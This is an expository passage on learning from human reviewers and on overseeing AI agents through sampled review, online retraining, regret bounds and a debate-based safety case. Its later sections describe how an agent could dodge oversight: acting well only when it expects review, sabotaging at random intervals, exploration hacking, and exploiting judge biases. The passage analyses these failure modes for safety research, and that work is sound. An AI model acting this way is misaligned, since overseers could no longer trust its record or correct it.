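A reviewer's past answers can sometimes determine the answer to a new question without any model of ratings or confidence. Réveillard and colleagues consider a support system that assigns each question one of N standard answers. Their cautious learner, described earlier, assumes that the questions with the same answer form a convex region, and it answers without the reviewer only when this assumption guarantees that it is right. The assumption holds, for instance, if every answer has one typical question and the reviewer always picks the answer whose typical question is closest to the new one.

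Suppose questions have two coordinates, and the reviewer gave the answer "reset your password" at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A new question at (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by these points, so the learner gives the same answer. A question at (3, 3) lies outside, so the learner sends it to the reviewer. If the reviewer gives the same answer again, the region grows into a quadrilateral that also contains (2.5, 2.5). The learner can use a standard linear program to check whether a new point is a weighted average of earlier ones. This avoids computing the shape of the region, which would be extremely slow in many dimensions.

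Real embeddings have too many dimensions for this. A region has no volume until it contains roughly as many labeled questions as there are dimensions, and covering much of the region takes exponentially more. The largest embedding Réveillard and colleagues tested has 4,096 dimensions, but their main dataset, built from Quora questions, has fewer than seven questions per answer.

Their practical version therefore also guesses outside the known regions. It measures the distance from the new question to each answer's region, and guesses the answer whose region is nearest if that distance is at most τ times the distance to the second nearest. With τ = 0.5, it guesses if the distances are 0.2 and 0.6 but asks if they are 0.2 and 0.3. At τ = 0 it behaves like the cautious learner, and at τ = 1 it almost never asks once it has an example of every answer.

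In the experiments, a correct guess earns 1, a call to the reviewer loses 1 and a wrong guess loses 10. Regret is measured against a learner that knows every answer, so a call adds 2 and a wrong guess adds 11. Guessing is better than calling the reviewer if the chance of an error is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Réveillard and colleagues first simulated 5,000 questions, either spread evenly over the space or clustered around a typical question for each answer. A learner that always asked the expert would have a regret of about 10,000.

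| Dimensions | Cautious, even | Cautious, clustered | With guessing, even | With guessing, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 130 | 110 | 106 |
| 4 | 2,972 | 2,337 | 1,593 | 573 |
| 10 | 9,489 | 8,821 | 5,233 | 23 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,559 | 23 |

In 50 dimensions, the cautious learner asked about almost every question. Guessing reduced the regret to almost nothing when the questions were clustered but hardly helped when they were spread evenly. Whether the method works therefore depends mainly on how well the embedding separates the answers.

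If the clusters are far enough apart, a simpler method also has a guarantee. It asks about every question until it has located the center of each cluster, then guesses the nearest one. When T is at most e^d and all N answers are equally common, its regret is proportional to N ln N. But the Quora dataset has 1,103 answers and only 7,365 questions. If all the answers were equally common, it would take about 8,400 questions on average to see each one at least once. On this dataset, the method's regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of questions.

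The version that guesses outside the regions had the lowest regret on the Quora questions, and its advantage over a perceptron that requests a label when its margin is small grew over time. However, the researchers supplied one example question for each answer at the start, and they chose the best value of τ for each embedding after seeing the results. This version also has no regret bound. Its guesses determine which questions the reviewer labels, so the labeled questions are no longer a random sample.

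### Slow, changing and mistaken reviews

In all these experiments, the judgments came from simulations or existing datasets, so the results do not show how the systems would work with live reviewers. Saketos and colleagues, for example, simulated the reviewers' speed with random numbers unrelated to the question. They point out that questions with low confidence scores may take longer to review. If so, the questions most worth sending to reviewers would also lengthen the queue most, and the cutoffs for sending them should be lower.

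The datasets also stay the same throughout a run. If users later asked harder questions, KL-PBD could miss the drop in the model's accuracy, like other learners that stop checking where they are confident. It would need both a minimum rate of random reviews and a way to discount its older results.

Reviewers' mistakes create a different problem. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the model is right 65% of the time, and reviewers err on 10% of questions, independently of the model. The reviewers then agree with the model 62% of the time. This is below the 69% cutoff that KL-PBD uses when the queue is empty at the end of a run, so KL-PBD sends the questions to the reviewers.

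But the reviewers' own errors raise the loss from sending a question from 0.31 to 0.41, while using the model's answer loses only 0.35. The learner therefore loses about 0.06 more than it needs to on each of these questions. Further reviews do not correct the mistake, because they only make the 62% estimate more precise. To set the right cutoff, the organization would have to measure the reviewers' error rate separately, for example by giving them some questions whose answers it already knows.

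## Overseeing an AI system by reviewing a sample of its decisions

Regret bounds also appear in arguments about how to keep advanced AI systems safe. An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments makes far more decisions than people can review, and its developers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. If they keep reviewing a sample of its decisions and retraining it on the results, a regret bound may limit the total harm it can do.

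### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which this could work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on his idea. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the average over a long period counts. Two numbers make this precise:

- ρ is the largest harm that a single decision can do.
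- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

The goal is to keep the total loss at most order ρk√T above that of an aligned system, meaning one that acts as its developers intend.

Suppose an AI agent decides a million refund claims for a company, and each decision can cost at most $100. If the developers retrain the agent after every decision, ρk√T is $100,000, or 10 cents per claim. Without learning, the loss could reach $100 million.

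k counts decisions, so it is larger for a faster system. If review and retraining take a day, k is 100 for an agent that decides 100 claims a day and 100,000 for one that decides 100,000.

### Adding up the harm

A regret bound limits a sum of losses, one per round, but a bad decision can have consequences much later. Christiano's argument assigns these consequences to rounds by replacing the aligned system with the actual one, one decision at a time. With three decisions, the results might be:

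| Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Value of the outcome | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | aligned | $300 | |
| actual | aligned | aligned | $290 | $10 |
| actual | actual | aligned | $290 | $0 |
| actual | actual | actual | $250 | $40 |

The total loss of $50 is the sum of the drops. Each drop compares two runs that differ only in who makes one decision, so it is at most ρ. The drop includes the later effects of that decision, such as further fraudulent claims that an approved one attracts, assuming an aligned system handles everything that follows.

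This makes limiting the total harm an ordinary online learning problem. If the losses are convex and reviewers can measure them, gradient descent keeps their sum within order ρ√T when there is no delay. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes the system's parameters slightly after each result, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, so the developers don't have to anticipate difficult cases. If fraudsters change their methods, the agent makes mistakes for a while and then adapts. Nobody can calculate the losses exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano therefore accepts a weaker guarantee that the system does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people know at the time.

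The factor k in ρk√T can be reduced to √k. Suppose k copies of the learner take turns, so that each handles every kth decision and receives the result of its last decision before making its next. Each copy has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so their total regret is of order ρ√(kT). *Online Learning* gives √(kT) as the optimal rate for a constant delay. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay does even less harm when the losses are independent random draws, because it then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

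### Reviewing one decision in a hundred

Now suppose the developers review each decision with probability ε and multiply the training signal from each reviewed decision by 1/ε. As with a fixed budget of random checks, this multiplies the regret bound by √(1/ε). Christiano's argument then suggests a total loss of order

ρk√(T/ε)

so reviewing 1% of decisions instead of all of them multiplies the bound by ten.

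The sampling step has a proof for convex losses. Gokcesu and Kozat (2019), in *Minimax Optimal Online Stochastic Learning for Sequences of Convex Functions*, study gradient descent when the learner sees each gradient only with some probability. The gradient is the list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each parameter. If this probability is always ε, their result gives

expected regret ≤ √2 × DG × √(T/ε)

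where D is the largest distance between two permitted parameter settings and G is the largest size of a gradient. The choice of parameters can change the loss in a round by at most DG, which therefore takes the place of ρ. Gokcesu and Kozat also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

If the review rate ε is the same for every decision, the developers can leave out the weight 1/ε, because the method adjusts its steps to the size of the signals it receives. They need the weights when the rate varies. For example, if they review 10% of large refunds and 0.5% of small ones, the weights are 10 and 200.

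For the million refund claims, leaving out constants, the two versions of the bound are:

| Delay k | Share reviewed | ρk√(T/ε) | ρ√(kT/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 100 | 100% | $10 million | $1 million |
| 100 | 1% | $100 million | $10 million |

In the last row, Christiano's more cautious formula gives no protection, since $100 million is the most the agent could lose anyway.

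The derivation requires a convex loss, correct reviews and a system that cannot tell which of its decisions the reviewers will see. All three assumptions are questionable for a large AI system.

### Neural networks are not convex

A loss is convex if the average of two parameter settings never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Neural network losses aren't convex, since averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. The bound for gradient descent therefore doesn't apply to neural networks.

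Christiano replies that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, the failure limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best system that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method needs, in any case, an explanation of why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He considers a similar bound plausible for neural networks but does not prove one.

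Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that with non-convex losses, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that its regret per round approaches zero, but a randomized one can reach total regret of order √T over T rounds. In each round, the randomized algorithm adds a random perturbation to the sum of all past losses and uses the parameters that minimize the result. This requires a procedure that finds nearly the best parameters. Suggala and Netrapalli consider this a reasonable assumption because gradient descent often seems to find such parameters for neural networks.

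However, their bound also grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, the bound falls below the trivial limit only after about 10¹⁸ rounds, ignoring constants. The √T rate is therefore a conjecture for large networks.

### Wrong reviews and predictable ones

Random mistakes by reviewers mostly average out over many rounds of training. Systematic mistakes don't, because training then rewards the wrong decisions. Let r₀ be the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after successful training. Buhl and colleagues add a term for these errors, which makes the bound of order

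ρk√T + ρr₀T

When reviewers check only a sample of decisions, the first term becomes ρk√(T/ε). In the refund example with k = 1, ε = 1% and r₀ = 1%, both terms are $1 million. In longer runs the second term is larger, because it grows in proportion to T. Reviewing more decisions doesn't reduce the second term, so the company would then gain more from improving its reviews than from doing more of them.

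In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect training to make the remaining errors harder to find. A system trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of those that remain are ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people would never make and don't think to look for.

Such errors matter even if every decision is low-stakes. Safeguards might ensure that any large change takes thousands of small steps, but if reviewers don't understand the steps, they can approve every one while the situation gets worse.

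The third assumption fails if the system recognizes a review in advance. Suppose an agent approves fraudulent claims in 5% of cases but behaves correctly whenever it expects a review, and it recognizes 90% of reviews. The reviewers will find an error rate of 0.5%. Weighting by 1/ε cannot correct this, because the reviewed decisions are no longer a random sample of the agent's behavior. Tossing the coin after the decision removes the most obvious clue, but the agent may find others, for example if reviewers only look at claims from certain customers.

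### Errors that come after deployment

A regret bound limits how many errors a system makes in total but not when it makes them. Suppose the bound allows 10,000 more errors than an aligned system would make, and the agent has made 9,000 of them by the end of training. It could be wrong 1,000 times in a row after deployment without violating the bound. The developers can't force these errors to happen earlier, because they would have to find every input the agent gets wrong.

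In a low-stakes setting, the developers can accept this risk. A thousand wrong refund decisions cost at most $100,000, and the average over the whole run stays low. But this only works if reviews and retraining continue after deployment and keep up with the system. Reviewers may be too slow, as with the review queues for language models, and then either k grows or the company has to slow the system down.

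According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, and the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. The regret argument provides no guarantee for a frozen model. If the inputs change, the model's errors can continue at the same rate until the developers train a new version.

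### Failures too rare for the sample

Random reviews are good at measuring common errors and poor at finding rare ones. If a system fails in one decision out of 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random checks include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

For a run of a million decisions, the chances are:

| Failures in the run | Chance that 10,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
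|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 29,500 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 950,000 |

If m random checks find no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/m, because a system with that failure rate would pass all m checks only 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. After 10,000 checks with no failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million decisions. Reviewers would need three million checks with no failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

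For the refund agent, 300 undetected failures cost at most $30,000, which is small compared with the regret bound. If one failure can cost a billion dollars, the same clean record provides almost no assurance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they appear. They measure each question's elicitation probability, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A test that records one answer per question shows only whether that answer was harmful, so it can miss a question whose elicitation probability is one in a thousand. That probability becomes important when many users ask similar questions.

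The method is based on how the highest probabilities grow with the number of questions. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of test questions have a probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in a thousand. The exponent has halved, from −6 to −3. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 questions should have a probability of about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. The actual forecasts fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test.

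Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across test sets of different sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions.

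The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest values, and they assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. They may therefore miss a failure that occurs only in a kind of situation the test didn't include.

Neither forecasting nor sampling can undo an irreversible act. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, so a system can satisfy the regret bound and still cause that loss, and retraining it afterward would be too late. Asking before acting could prevent the loss, but the method of Plaut and colleagues requires a mentor who is almost always safe. Buhl and colleagues suggest reviewing several candidate actions before the system takes one, but they expect this to help only partly.

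### A safety case that relies on continued training

A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results in a research paper.

One method of review is debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer or action is right, a judge decides who wins, and training rewards the systems accordingly. To save effort, the debaters follow only one branch of the argument, and the judge rules on the last sub-question. Researchers hope that honesty is the debaters' best strategy, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

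The safety case makes four claims. Here r₀ and r stand for error rates that Buhl and colleagues write as ε′ and ε.

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a share r₀ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above r, which is slightly higher than r₀.
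4. A system with an error rate of r cannot cause unacceptable harm in this deployment.

The company uses two copies of the system. One answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and the company monitors its conversations. The other works in a data center with no outside connection. It receives a research question, works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a paper. The company then resets the data center. Buhl and colleagues expect 12 hours of this work to replace one or two weeks of human labor.

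The third claim depends on continued online training. A system that was honest in training might behave differently in deployment because the questions have changed, or because it was only pretending to be honest. To prevent this, the company uses debate to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and retrains the system every k steps with the same rewards as before, so that the system always faces the same pressure to be honest.

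The audit rate in this plan is 100%, which is possible because the judge is a model that imitates human judgments. A shortage of human reviewers would therefore affect the simulated judge's accuracy, and through it r₀, but not the number of decisions the judge reviews.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and argue that sabotage requires several bad actions. Suppose it requires five, the agent performs 1,000 actions in each period, and r is 0.1%. The agent then takes one bad action per period on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of five or more in a period is about 0.4%.

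But an agent could deliberately sabotage one period in five and behave perfectly in the others, with the same average. Resetting the data center doesn't prevent this, because the agent could choose at random when to misbehave. The argument therefore requires a limit on the errors within each period. Retraining can help provide this limit if it happens many times during the period, so k would have to be much smaller than 1,000.

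The company also checks the finished paper separately. It trains a version of the system to assess the paper, runs several debates, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only about one false paper in 1,000 would pass ten debates. But a flaw that the judge systematically overlooks would pass every time. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a finding by Konstantinos Voudouris of the same institute that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge.

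Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Online training can't correct this, because it can only reward behavior that the system tries.

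It is also uncertain whether AI research is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues think it plausibly is, because the agent can affect the world only through what leaves the data center. But Buhl, Pfau and Irving, three of the four researchers behind the safety case, describe a danger in their 2026 paper with Bowkis that exists even when systems are not trying to sabotage anything. If the research concerns the safety of the next AI system, a mistaken conclusion could lead the company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

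Many small errors can contribute to such a conclusion. Ten papers may each give some evidence that the next system is safe, but if they all depend on the same false assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results, even though each paper could pass review. Bowkis and colleagues still regard online learning as a promising way to maintain a system's performance when its inputs change. They are more concerned about research tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because continued training would reinforce the errors.
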